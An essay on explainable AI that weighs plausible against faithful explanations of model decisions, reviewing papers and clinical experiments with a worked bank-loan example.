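Some other features that made rules plausible had little to do with their quality. In a third experiment, participants also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. In one pair, "English-language films are bad" was right for 52% of 995 films, and "English-language films released in 2010 are bad" was right for 53% of 55. Participants tended to favour rules with a higher percentage, but the number of films had no detectable effect, even though 55 films are much weaker evidence than 995. Rules were also more plausible if they contained a condition that people considered relevant, and one such condition could be enough. If loan officers react in the same way, they will find "postcode and low income" more plausible than "postcode" alone, because income seems relevant to a loan.

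The participants were not experts, and Fürnkranz and colleagues want other researchers to repeat the experiments in other domains. They conclude that plausibility is a neglected part of interpretability and that researchers should develop ways to optimize it. Their results could also be a reason not to optimize it, because a developer who tuned a system to get the best ratings for rules about cities would have been optimizing for a misunderstanding of the word "and".

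### Changing the reasons or changing the explanation

Pazzani and Fürnkranz both studied rules that make the decisions themselves. If a hospital replaces an absurd rule with a sensible one, the reasons for its decisions also change, so the explanation remains faithful. The bank could likewise build a new model that ignores postcodes. If that model rejected someone for her low income, "low income" would be a faithful explanation. It would not be faithful if the bank kept the old model and changed only what the loan officer reads.

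Replacing the model may sometimes have little downside. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method that learns rules whose conditions are related, without a significant loss of accuracy. For instance, a program that separates mainland French departments from overseas ones could use latitude and longitude, or combine a geographic fact with a demographic one. Both rules divide the departments similarly, but people tend to trust rules more if their conditions are related. When two models are equally good, it is hard to object to choosing the one people find easier to accept.

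None of this helps a developer who already has a model whose reasons are absurd and wants people to use it. The argument from trust assumes that the system is accurate, but the loan officer has to decide whether to rely on it in a particular case without knowing whether it is right. An absurd reason is some evidence that it is wrong. *Towards a Unified Framework* itself says that a faithful but implausible explanation indicates a problem with the model, such as a tendency to pick up on noise in its training data.

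If developers make every system's reasons look acceptable, the officer loses that evidence. He will trust the good systems more, as the argument intends, but also the bad ones. Sometimes his suspicion will be mistaken, because an odd-looking rule can be accurate. The developer can then show him how often the rule has been right, and over how many cases. The film experiment suggests that people will need help interpreting the number of cases.

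The argument gives developers a good reason to build models that reason sensibly and to publish evidence of the models' accuracy. It supports making explanations more convincing only when the system deserves the trust they produce, and a convincing explanation can't by itself establish that the system deserves it.

### Reasons in the terms of the task

The remaining argument starts from what people do with explanations:

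1. People want explanations so that they can do their jobs or make decisions.
2. For that they need reasons in the terms of the task, such as a patient's symptoms, and not in the terms of the model.
3. **Thus:** explanations should make sense within the task, even if they describe the model less exactly.

In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose a new kind of system on this basis, which they call "Explanatory AI". Existing methods answer "How did the AI decide?", while Explanatory AI would use a language model to answer "Why does this make sense?" In the first version of the paper, they write that such systems put "contextual plausibility" ahead of strict correspondence with the algorithm.

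They based this partly on interviews and observations with six nursing staff at facilities in Germany. The staff wanted systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual", short instructions, translations and videos that show how to apply a bandage. Nobody asked how a model worked. According to one of the researchers' notes, technical transparency was irrelevant because users didn't understand the concepts behind it. Less reassuringly, another note records that some caregivers felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation", even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic.

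These are useful observations about how nurses like to receive information, but they are weak evidence about faithfulness. Most of the published quotations concern paperwork, training and language barriers. Meske and colleagues had not built a system for the staff to try, so they couldn't test whether someone who had acted on an unfaithful explanation would still not care how it was made. In a revised version, they add interviews with six AI experts and say they have no evidence that Explanatory AI improves comprehension, decisions, safety or people's ability to judge when to trust a system.

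It is also unclear why reasons given in the terms of the task must be less faithful. A loan officer can already understand and act on a reason such as "postcode". Some questions involve no model to be faithful to, as when a new nurse asks why staff turn stroke patients every two hours and is told that it prevents pressure sores. This kind of answer is a problem when the person wants to know how a system reached its recommendation.

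An example in the first version of the paper shows how easily that can happen. A hospital's AI system recommends a lower dose of a patient's medication. SHAP, a common explanation method that gives each input a positive or negative share of the model's output, assigns +0.15 to her kidney tests, +0.12 to her age and −0.08 to her recent blood pressure readings. The friendlier explanation is that her blood pressure has been consistently good and her kidney function has declined a little.

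The friendly explanation is much easier to read, and it sounds like something a good doctor would say. But the kidney tests and the blood pressure have opposite signs, so one of the two reasons it gives for a lower dose actually counted against it. It also leaves out her age, which had a larger effect than her blood pressure. The numbers are only an invented example, and Meske and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, but a nurse who saw only the friendly version would have no way to notice these problems.

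In the stricter revised version, Meske and colleagues write that plausibility doesn't substitute for fidelity, truth or validity within the domain. A system may leave out a secondary factor, but it may not assert a reason that the thing it is explaining doesn't support, and by default it should withhold any explanation it can't verify. These conditions leave little of the original idea that plausibility comes first. The remaining argument is for short, relevant and clearly written explanations, which is a case for understandability.

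### When is a simplification false?

The bank could try to exploit the rule about secondary factors. The applicant's income did lower her score by 3 points, so "low income" has some basis in the model, and the bank might claim that it only left out a secondary factor. But it left out her postcode, which no reasonable person would call secondary.

A philosopher might defend the bank by pointing out that good explanations are often literally false. Many explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simple one that works in a completely different way, so critics say that they offer only rationalizations. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection. Like Sullivan, he appeals to idealization in science, and he replies that a simple model can misrepresent an AI system and still give people genuine understanding of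 it. On this view, an explanation may state something untrue as well as leave things out.

Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "The model used only your postcode." This is false, because the model also used her income and the rest of her file. But it correctly implies that an average postcode would have got her the loan and that an average income wouldn't have.

We can calculate when this idealization misleads. An average applicant scores 571 + 48 + 3 = 622. Suppose a loan requires a score of 600. If the model really used only her postcode, she could lose up to 22 points for it and still be accepted. In fact she has already lost 3 points for her income, so she can lose only 19. The false explanation will mislead her only if she moves to a district that costs her more than 19 points and no more than 22. For any other move, it correctly predicts whether she would get the loan.

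"Low income" leads her to wrong predictions about both an average postcode and an average income. Both explanations are false if taken literally, but "the model looked only at your postcode" helps her understand the model and "low income" doesn't. The loan officer finds the postcode explanation harder to accept. Fleisher's defence of idealization therefore covers falsehoods that help people understand a system, and an explanation can be agreeable without doing that.

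Nyrup and Robinson (2022) give a different philosophical defence in *Explanatory Pragmatism*, arguing that how well someone can explain a system depends on the audience and their purposes. On their account, a good explanation gives its audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need. The rejected applicant and an auditor may therefore need different explanations of the same decision.

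This is a good argument against looking for one best explanation, but it doesn't justify the explanation "low income", because both the applicant and the auditor would draw false conclusions from that explanation. The audience's purposes determine which facts are relevant, but not whether an account of the decision is true.

The case is harder when the explainer's purpose is to convince. A doctor might want a patient to accept a treatment the doctor knows is correct, and a simple, agreeable reason might be more persuasive than the real one. Nyrup and Robinson say that their framework makes disagreements about purposes visible. Here the disagreement is about whether the doctor may decide what the patient needs to believe. Someone who answers yes is relying on a view about paternalism that doesn't follow from the idea that explanations depend on their audience.

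### Do people explain themselves any better?

Another defence is that nobody holds people to this standard. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

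Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgments. Instead, they report causes that seem plausible, much as an outsider would. If that is right, people's explanations of their own choices are often plausible without being faithful.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people demand more of algorithms than they could ever get from a judge or a loan officer. People justify what they do by giving practical reasons, not by describing their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should also give practical reasons rather than try to describe the system's internal architecture.

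This argument is persuasive about the level of detail. The rejected applicant doesn't need to see every coefficient, and a bank that demanded perfect faithfulness from its model while taking its loan officers at their word would be inconsistent. But "postcode" is already a practical reason. Zerilli and colleagues don't settle whether the reason given has to be the one the system relied on, and their comparison with people doesn't show that a false reason is acceptable.

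People don't always take each other at their word, either. To test employers for discrimination, researchers send them matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, rather than asking them for their reasons. This kind of test is much easier to run on a model. The bank can change one field in the applicant's file and get a new score immediately, but a loan officer who saw her file a second time might remember her. More is also at stake with a model, because it may decide every application the bank receives. It can therefore be reasonable to hold the model to a higher standard, even if people's explanations are just as bad.

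Nisbett and Wilson's findings are another reason to be wary of training a system on explanations written by people. Perhaps some of the loan officers who wrote "low income" in the bank's old rejection letters were also influenced by the applicant's address, and sincerely denied it. In that case the reasons in the letters may not even explain the officers' own decisions, let alone the model's.

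## The argument that plausibility should be dropped as a criterion

Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept that people like plausible explanations and are more willing to act on them, and this is what worries them. Their argument in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* comes down to four steps:

1. People want explanations partly so that they can tell when an AI system is wrong.
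2. People are more likely to accept a decision if its explanation is convincing.
3. Developers who choose explanation methods for plausibility get more convincing explanations of wrong decisions as well as right ones.
4. **Thus:** choosing methods for plausibility leads people to accept more wrong decisions, which defeats the purpose of explaining them.

This goes further than the objection in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that plausibility scores ignore how the model works.

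The paper's recommendation became stronger between versions. In an earlier version, Jin, Li and Hamarneh "do not recommend" plausibility as a criterion. In the fourth, from May 2025, they write that researchers "should stop using" it to evaluate or optimize explanation methods. In both versions, they still accept measuring plausibility to find out whether explanations help people catch errors. In the fourth, they also count 62, rather than 68, of the 181 reviewed papers as having used plausibility.

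### Eight reasons to want plausible explanations

The fourth version lists eight reasons that people might give for the criterion:

1. People judge each other's explanations by how plausible they are.
2. Explanation methods are meant to imitate human explanations.
3. A plausible explanation is a sign that the prediction is right.
4. A plausible explanation is a sign that the model has learned the features people use.
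5. Plausible explanations make a system more transparent.
6. Plausible explanations increase people's trust in a system.
7. Trust helps people and AI systems perform better together.
8. Plausible explanations are easier to understand.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh respond to the point about how people judge each other by arguing that an AI explanation should work like an opposition party or a peer reviewer, whose job is to find faults. Rewarding a method for plausibility is then a bit like rewarding reviewers for pleasing authors. The analogy fits when a doctor is checking a diagnosis or an auditor is looking for discrimination, but less well when someone wants to learn from a reliable system.

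Proponents of dropping plausibility largely follow Jacovi and Goldberg in holding that human explanations can't be the standard of accuracy and that only tests of faithfulness can establish that a system is transparent.

Their reply about right predictions is more ambitious. A decision can be right or wrong and its explanation plausible or implausible, which gives four combinations. The ideal is a right decision with a plausible explanation. An implausible explanation of a wrong decision usefully warns the reader, and an implausible explanation of a right decision may point to something new. A plausible explanation of a wrong decision is misleading, and they call such explanations "always logically invalid" because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion.

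The appeal to logic fails because few good reasons for a decision are valid arguments in that sense. The nurse did have a modest income, which was a reason to expect trouble with repayments, but she would have repaid the loan. A doctor can reason impeccably from a scan and still be wrong. Jin, Li and Hamarneh only need the weaker claim that explanations should be plausible more often when decisions are right than when they are wrong. People usually expect this of each other, but developers rarely ensure it for AI explanations.

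### The bee and the flower

Jin, Li and Hamarneh concede much more to the idea that plausible explanations are easier to understand. They divide a reader's reasoning into picking out a feature in the input, knowing what it is, and seeing how it leads to the prediction.

They apply this to the classifier that tells bees from flies. When the heat map highlights an unlabelled patch of background, the reader can't name the feature, so she can't see how it leads to "bee". If the heat map highlights the insect's distinctive features, she can fill in every step from what she knows about bees. Labelling the background patch as a flower also lets her complete the reasoning, though the patch is still just as implausible a reason for the classification.

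They conclude that plausible features are sufficient for understanding but not necessary. A developer who scores explanations by overlap with human rationales would therefore reject the labelled flower, and might never think of adding labels. They also doubt that small improvements in plausibility help much, because a heat map whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 may still be too ambiguous to read.

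It's doubtful that plausible features are sufficient, so Jin, Li and Hamarneh could have conceded less. Suppose the heat map covers the bee's body. Most readers will assume that the classifier recognized the stripes, but it may have responded to the colour yellow, in which case it will also classify a yellow fly as a bee. Those readers would think they understood the classifier but be wrong about how it works.

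A month after their fourth version, Dembinsky and colleagues still listed plausibility as a property explanations should have, arguing that it makes them easier to accept and interpret. But they also connect it with two requirements from other researchers, that an explanation be specific to the decision and that it be unambiguous. The labelled flower could meet both. A developer could keep those two requirements and drop the requirement that explanations match human expectations.

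### Changing the model or changing the method

Jin, Li and Hamarneh are more sympathetic to the idea that plausible explanations reveal what a model has learned. They compare an explanation method to a telescope and the model to the object being observed. A plausibility score depends on both the method and the model, so a higher score could mean a better model or a method that makes the model look better. They distinguish three cases according to what developers change.

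| What developers change to raise plausibility | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The model only | The model learns to use the features people use, and may make fewer errors |
| The explanation method only | The model makes the same decisions, with more convincing explanations |
| Both | A mixture of the two effects |

Many explanation methods are fixed procedures with nothing to train. If developers use such a method and reward plausible explanations during training, only the model can change. Its explanations then become more plausible because its decisions have changed. The same would happen if the bank built a new model that ignored postcodes.

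Choosing between finished methods belongs in the second row, because the model stays the same. Suppose a model grades 85% of scans correctly. Doctors find method A's explanations convincing 60% of the time and method B's 80% of the time, whether or not the grade is right.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanations of right grades | 51 | 68 |
| Convincing explanations of wrong grades | 9 | 12 |

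The model makes the same 15 errors per 100 scans under either method. Method B scores higher on plausibility, but it gives the doctors three more misleading explanations, which make the model's errors look reasonable.

The argument depends on method B making explanations more plausible whether or not the grade is right. If it had done so only for right grades, the number of misleading explanations would have stayed at nine. The argument also assumes that the same decision can be explained in more than one way. Two perfectly faithful methods can still report different facts about a decision, or present the same facts differently, but they can't differ as freely as two unfaithful ones. Much of the extra plausibility may therefore come from methods that misdescribe the model, and testing for faithfulness would already remove that part of the harm.

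When developers train the model and the explanation method together, the fourth version requires gains in plausibility to come from the model's learning, so plausibility must not rise faster than the quality of the predictions. Jin, Li and Hamarneh express this as a "correlation coefficient" of no more than 1, but a correlation can never exceed 1, so they presumably mean the ratio of the two increases. The idea is sensible, but even with a ratio nobody could apply it yet, because a developer would first have to decide how much overlap with a doctor's outline counts as equal to one percentage point of accuracy.

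### Does trust in decisions add up to trust in the system?

According to the argument from trust, people who trust a system's individual decisions will come to trust the system. Jin, Li and Hamarneh agree that plausible explanations increase trust in individual decisions but deny that this leads to trust in the system.

The argument draws on a theory in which trust between people develops in stages. At first we trust others because we think they'd be punished for cheating us. Later we trust them because we can predict what they will do, and eventually because we believe they'll protect our interests without supervision. Predictability helps even if the other person is unreliable. You can work quite well with a colleague who always delivers a week late. On this view, an explanation should help people predict when the AI will be wrong, which means it should sometimes lower their trust in a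 decision.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh expect misleading explanations to destroy trust in the long run. That happens only if people find out they were misled. The loan officer who refuses the nurse will never learn that she would have repaid, because she never gets the loan. A doctor may discover a mistake months later, or not at all if another hospital takes over the patient. A bank could probably keep its officers' trust for years with convincing explanations of bad decisions. The better objection is that this trust would be undeserved, even if nobody notices.

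### When persuasion makes people more accurate

More trust in individual decisions can also be good. Jin, Li and Hamarneh imagine a model that is right 90% of the time and two explanation methods that differ only in plausibility. With the more plausible one, doctors accept the AI's answer in an extra 5% of cases, or 50 more out of 1,000. Since the explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, 5 of those 50 are wrong, and the rate of misleading cases rises by half a percentage point.

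But this leaves out what the doctors would have decided on their own. Assuming those 50 cases are typical, the extra persuasion does net harm only if the doctors are more accurate than the AI. If they are right 80% of the time, they would have got 10 of the 50 wrong, so the more plausible method prevents 5 errors overall. It adds 3 errors if they are right 96% of the time, because they would have got only 2 wrong.

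The paper's first theorem generalizes this reasoning. Let h be the person's accuracy, m the AI's, and t the accuracy of the two together. For each case, the person either accepts the AI's answer or gives her own. If she accepts a fraction a of the answers, regardless of whether they are right, then

t = a × m + (1 − a) × h

With h = 0.80, m = 0.85 and a = 0.70, this gives

t = 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.835

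The pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. No other value of a would raise its accuracy above 0.85, because a weighted average can't exceed the larger of its two numbers. In general, if plausibility is independent of whether the AI is right, then t ≤ max(h, m) (Theorem 1). The pair therefore can't achieve complementary performance, meaning greater accuracy together than either has alone.

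Persuasion may well help, up to the limit the theorem sets. If more convincing explanations raised acceptance from 70% to 90%, t would rise from 0.835 to 0.845, an improvement a hospital manager might welcome.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh reply that at the ceiling the doctor contributes nothing. The hospital could get the same accuracy by letting the AI decide alone, and the doctor has lost her autonomy either way. They also refuse to trade ethics against performance, comparing the two to a car's brakes and engine. Their point about the doctor's contribution is good. If the hospital employs doctors to check the AI, explanations that persuade them to stop checking waste their time and give patients false reassurance. The comparison with a car is less helpful, because brakes do slow a car down and somebody has to decide when to use them.

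### What it takes to beat both

For the pair to do better than the AI alone in this setup, the person has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose she accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, and her own errors are independent of the AI's. Out of 1,000 cases:

- The AI is right in 850 cases, and she accepts 765 of those answers.
- The AI is wrong in 150 cases, and she accepts 45 of those answers.
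- She decides the other 190 cases herself and gets 80% of them right, which is 152.

The pair is right in 765 + 152 = 917 cases, so t = 0.917. Writing f_r for the fraction of right answers she accepts and f_w for the fraction of wrong ones, the general formula is

t = h + m(1 − h) × f_r − h(1 − m) × f_w

Accepting a right answer helps only if she would have been wrong, hence the (1 − h), and accepting a wrong answer hurts only if she would have been right.

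Theorem 2 comes from requiring t to be greater than both h and m. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the condition is

E[f_r] > [h(1 − m) / (m(1 − h))] × E[f_w] + (m − h) / (m(1 − h))

where E means the average over all cases. If the person is at least as accurate as the AI, the same condition applies without the last term. In words, people must accept right answers often enough to make up for the wrong ones they accept. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, they must also make up for the accuracy lost whenever they overrule it.

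With our numbers, the condition is roughly f_r > 0.71 × f_w + 0.29. Someone who accepts 30% of the AI's wrong answers must accept more than 51% of its right ones, and someone who accepts 60% of the wrong answers must accept more than 72% of the right ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates needn't be large when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If the person's accuracy were only 0.65, the 72% threshold would rise to 87%. Jin, Li and Hamarneh also ran a simulation in which complementary performance became easier to achieve as the two accuracies got closer. The simulation used the theorem's assumptions, so it checks the algebra but doesn't show how people behave.

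They infer that the average plausibility of explanations must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose a doctor accepts an answer only if she rates its explanation's plausibility at least 6 out of 10. Half the explanations of right answers get 6 and the other half get 0, while every explanation of a wrong answer gets 5. The average is then 3 for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, but she accepts half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, and t is 0.885. Developers who want to use the theorem should therefore measure how often explanations make people accept an answer, rather than average ratings.

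Both theorems also assume that acceptance depends only on plausibility, although people have other grounds for accepting an answer. Suppose our doctor is sure about 60 of 100 scans and gets 57 of them right. She is unsure about the other 40 and would get 23 right on her own, for a total of 80. The AI gets 85% right in both groups. If she follows it only when she's unsure, she gets 57 right on her own and 34 with its help, so together they get 91 right. She doesn't use the explanations, so the result would be the same even if they were equally plausible for right and wrong answers.

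An earlier version of the paper acknowledges that its setup is the simplest possible: a person either hands the decision to the AI or makes it independently. But the example also gives Jin, Li and Hamarneh a better argument against persuasion than Theorem 1 does. The doctor was already using the AI well. If very convincing explanations led her to follow it even when she was sure of her own judgment, the pair's accuracy would fall from 0.91 to 0.85.

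### The neurosurgeons and the sixteen methods

The evidence that plausibility increases acceptance comes from an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, who each classified brain tumours on 25 MRI scans as high-grade or low-grade. For each scan, a surgeon made an initial judgment, saw the AI's grade and a heat map, and made a final decision. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment.

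Jin, Li and Hamarneh reanalysed 744 of these decisions. The mean rating was 6.45 in the 649 cases where the surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 in the 95 where it didn't. The difference was statistically significant, and plausible explanations were still associated with more agreement after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was.

Agreement is a weak sign of trust. With only two grades to choose from, a surgeon who never looks at the AI's answer will often agree with it by chance. If the surgeon is right 80% of the time, the AI 85%, and their errors are independent, they'll agree on 71% of scans. Jin, Li and Hamarneh admit that they couldn't separate such cases from real acceptance. They argue that including these cases probably makes the difference in ratings look smaller than it is, provided that surgeons who privately rejected the AI's advice rated its explanations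 as poorly as those who openly overruled it.

That seems unlikely. Suppose a surgeon has already decided that a tumour is high-grade because of one bright region, and the AI then highlights the same region and gives the same grade. She will rate the heat map highly and agree with the AI, even though the heat map didn't influence her. The adjustment for easy scans doesn't remove this problem, because surgeons can disagree about the same scan. A better comparison would use only cases where a surgeon's initial judgment differed from the AI's, and check whether surgeons were more likely to change their minds when they rated the heat map higher. Better still, an experimenter could assign more and less plausible explanations at random.

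The other main evidence comes from a test of explanation methods. Jin, Li and Hamarneh applied 16 heat-map methods to five similar models that grade brain tumours, with an average accuracy of about 89%. Each method explained the five models' predictions on 74 scans, 370 predictions in all. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted features that fell inside a human outline of the tumour. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility was high, the model gave the correct grade a low probability, and the gap between the two was large enough. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger number of misleading explanations, with a high rank correlation.

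This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the definition nearly guarantees it. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, so the probabilities were the same for every method. A method whose explanations generally score higher will therefore have more of them above the threshold. It could avoid this only by scoring high for right predictions and low for wrong ones. The result suggests that the more plausible methods weren't selective enough to do so. It doesn't show whether doctors would have accepted more wrong grades, since no doctors took part in this comparison.

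The methods also differed in how faithful they were. Jin, Li and Hamarneh say in the earlier version that they don't know whether the pattern would hold among only highly faithful methods. The five methods with similarly high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but five were too few for a statistical test. This uncertainty matters because their argument is supposed to apply even to faithful explanations.

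They also claim that a method chosen for plausibility on one model may lose its advantage on another. Across 12 methods, average plausibility on brain tumours correlated only moderately with average plausibility on knee lesions. Plausibility was also significantly higher for the brain models than for the knee models, whose accuracy was only about 70%. They suggest that plausibility depends partly on the model's accuracy and the task's difficulty. That would give some support to the idea that plausible explanations are a sign of a good model, although the brain models may also have scored higher just because brain tumours fill more of the image than knee lesions.

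The two theorems make it important to know whether plausibility is independent of correctness. In an earlier study of the same two medical tasks, members of the team found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions, but that doesn't prove independence. In another study, of 16 methods on brain tumours, they found correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reasonably treat these low correlations as a reason to doubt the methods, but Theorem 1 requires complete independence. With our usual accuracies, someone who accepted 75% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones would score 0.8555, just above the AI alone.

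### Would a confidence score do as well?

Jin, Li and Hamarneh want researchers to use plausibility "as a means, not as an end". After testing a method for faithfulness, developers would check whether its explanations look less plausible when the model is wrong. To find biases, they would check whether the explanations look odd when the model relies on something it shouldn't. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite one such test on chest X-rays, in which two of six methods were highly sensitive to a misleading signal.

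A simpler tool for catching errors would be a confidence score, such as "92% confident", displayed beside the model's answer. Theorem 2 depends only on how often people accept right and wrong answers, so a confidence score that led them to accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would also produce 0.917. The earlier version says that anything that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones is promising, including estimates of uncertainty. It adds that showing both a confidence score and an explanation may overload people, and suggests combining them so that an explanation's plausibility reflects the model's uncertainty.

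The combination has no obvious benefit. To make explanations less plausible when the model is probably wrong, a developer first needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. She could show that estimate to the doctor directly. Turning it into a more or less convincing heat map can't improve the estimate, and the doctor will find the heat map harder to read than a percentage.

Explanations tuned in this way could also become less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong would satisfy the substitute goal. Jin, Li and Hamarneh rule it out by requiring faithfulness first, but faithfulness can still conflict with the substitute goal. The bank's model refused the nurse because of her income, so a faithful explanation has to mention that, and the loan officer will find the explanation convincing. A method that made it less convincing would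 have to hide or distort the model's reason.

A faithful explanation can still reveal mistakes that a confidence score can't. The classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow will be very confident that a husky in the snow is a wolf, but a heat map covering the snow shows the mistake to anyone who knows what a wolf is. The person supplies knowledge that the model lacks, and the heat map only has to be accurate, without being tuned to look implausible.

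This doesn't help the nurse, since the model's reason for refusing her was ordinary. For cases like hers, Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest also showing the explanation for the second most likely answer. The officer would then see "low income" as the reason to refuse and perhaps "steady job, no missed payments" as the reason to approve, and would have to think about which was better. They also want developers to tell users how often a system's explanations are misleading, much as a medicine's label lists its side effects. They leave testing whether either measure works to future user studies.

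## How plausible explanations affect high-stakes decisions

A convincing explanation can give people a false idea of how a model works, as "low income" does for the rejected applicant. It can also lead them to accept a wrong decision, as "low income" does in the nurse's case.

Most experiments on convincing explanations measure whether people accept wrong decisions. Faithful explanations can also lead people to accept wrong decisions, so these experiments alone don't show that unfaithfulness is the problem. An experiment on bail decisions examined whether people form a false idea of the model.

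### Leaving out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that lawyers would reject if they saw how it worked, then tried to explain it in a way that would make them accept it. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender.

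The model did the reverse. It was a short list of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. Because people could read the rules, Lakkaraju and Bastani could show some students the model itself and see how many would trust it knowing how it worked. They also produced three other lists of rules that imitated the model's predictions. Each of 41 students saw one of the four lists and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

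| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender? | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates? | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each list, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 10% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The reasons the students gave also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared on the list.

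A list that omits race can match the model's predictions 98% of the time because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value. The model uses one and the explanation uses the other, so their predictions are always the same. If everyone in the bank's low-scoring districts also had a low income, "low income" would predict their rejections equally well. The researchers warned the students that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw the first or third imitation still trusted the model.

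These explanations were deliberately deceptive, but an honest developer could produce something similar. The program that searched for the imitations could add a bonus for each feature the students wanted to see, which amounts to a plausibility score. For the first and third imitations, it was also set to exclude race and gender. The usual overlap score would push a method toward leaving out race too, since few lawyers would mark race as a reason to refuse bail.

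Lakkaraju and Bastani let the remaining six students question the system, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people can recover from a misleading summary if they can ask for the details it leaves out.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

The students judged a whole model, but a clinician usually judges one recommendation at a time. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The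 Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

Clinicians who saw a standard model's predictions and explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than their baseline. When the predictions came from a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

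This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that faithful explanations will expose bad models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians should have found that suspicious. Perhaps they didn't understand the explanations, since highlighting a patch of an X-ray doesn't make clear that the model is using bone density. A written label naming the feature might have helped.

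The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations need to be understandable than that plausible ones do harm. The explanations of the biased models weren't plausible, and biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy even when they saw no explanation.

Another randomized experiment, published in 2024, compared two ways of explaining AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight X-rays and then saw diagnoses from what they believed was an AI system. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supported the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

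| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped significantly when the advice was right. The small difference for wrong advice was not significant, though the researchers say they may have had too few of these cases to detect an effect. Physicians who saw boxes also followed the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so a developer who had collected only these ratings would have missed the effect on physicians' decisions.

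Physicians who saw boxes were about as accurate as they would have been if they had always agreed with the AI. They got 586 of 774 readings right, and the AI's advice was right for 583 of the 774. Physicians who saw typical examples did worse, getting 679 of 961 right, compared with 723 for the AI.

About three-quarters of the diagnoses that followed wrong advice were wrong. The AI probably didn't cause all of these errors, because some of the X-rays were difficult. The experiment had no comparison group that read the X-rays without advice, and none that received advice without an explanation. It also couldn't test faithfulness, because the AI was simulated. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples, so there was no model for these explanations to describe.

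### Explanations that help or make no difference

Some experiments have found that explanations improve decisions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared X-rays with and without marks showing where the suggested condition was, and found that the marks helped physicians who weren't radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports that explained advice helped.

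In both experiments, all the advice was correct, so anything that made people more willing to accept it would have improved their decisions. An experiment that uses only wrong answers has the opposite bias, because any increase in acceptance looks like harm. Researchers need to test an explanation on both right and wrong answers, and weight the results by how often the system is wrong, to measure its overall effect.

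Physicians' accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher with boxes than with typical examples when the advice was right, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. If both differences are real, the boxes improve overall accuracy as long as the system is right more than a quarter of the time. Higher accuracy doesn't make them safe, since a missed collapsed lung may be much more serious than a false alarm.

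Sometimes explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that in the experiment with the neurosurgeons, the AI's grade raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

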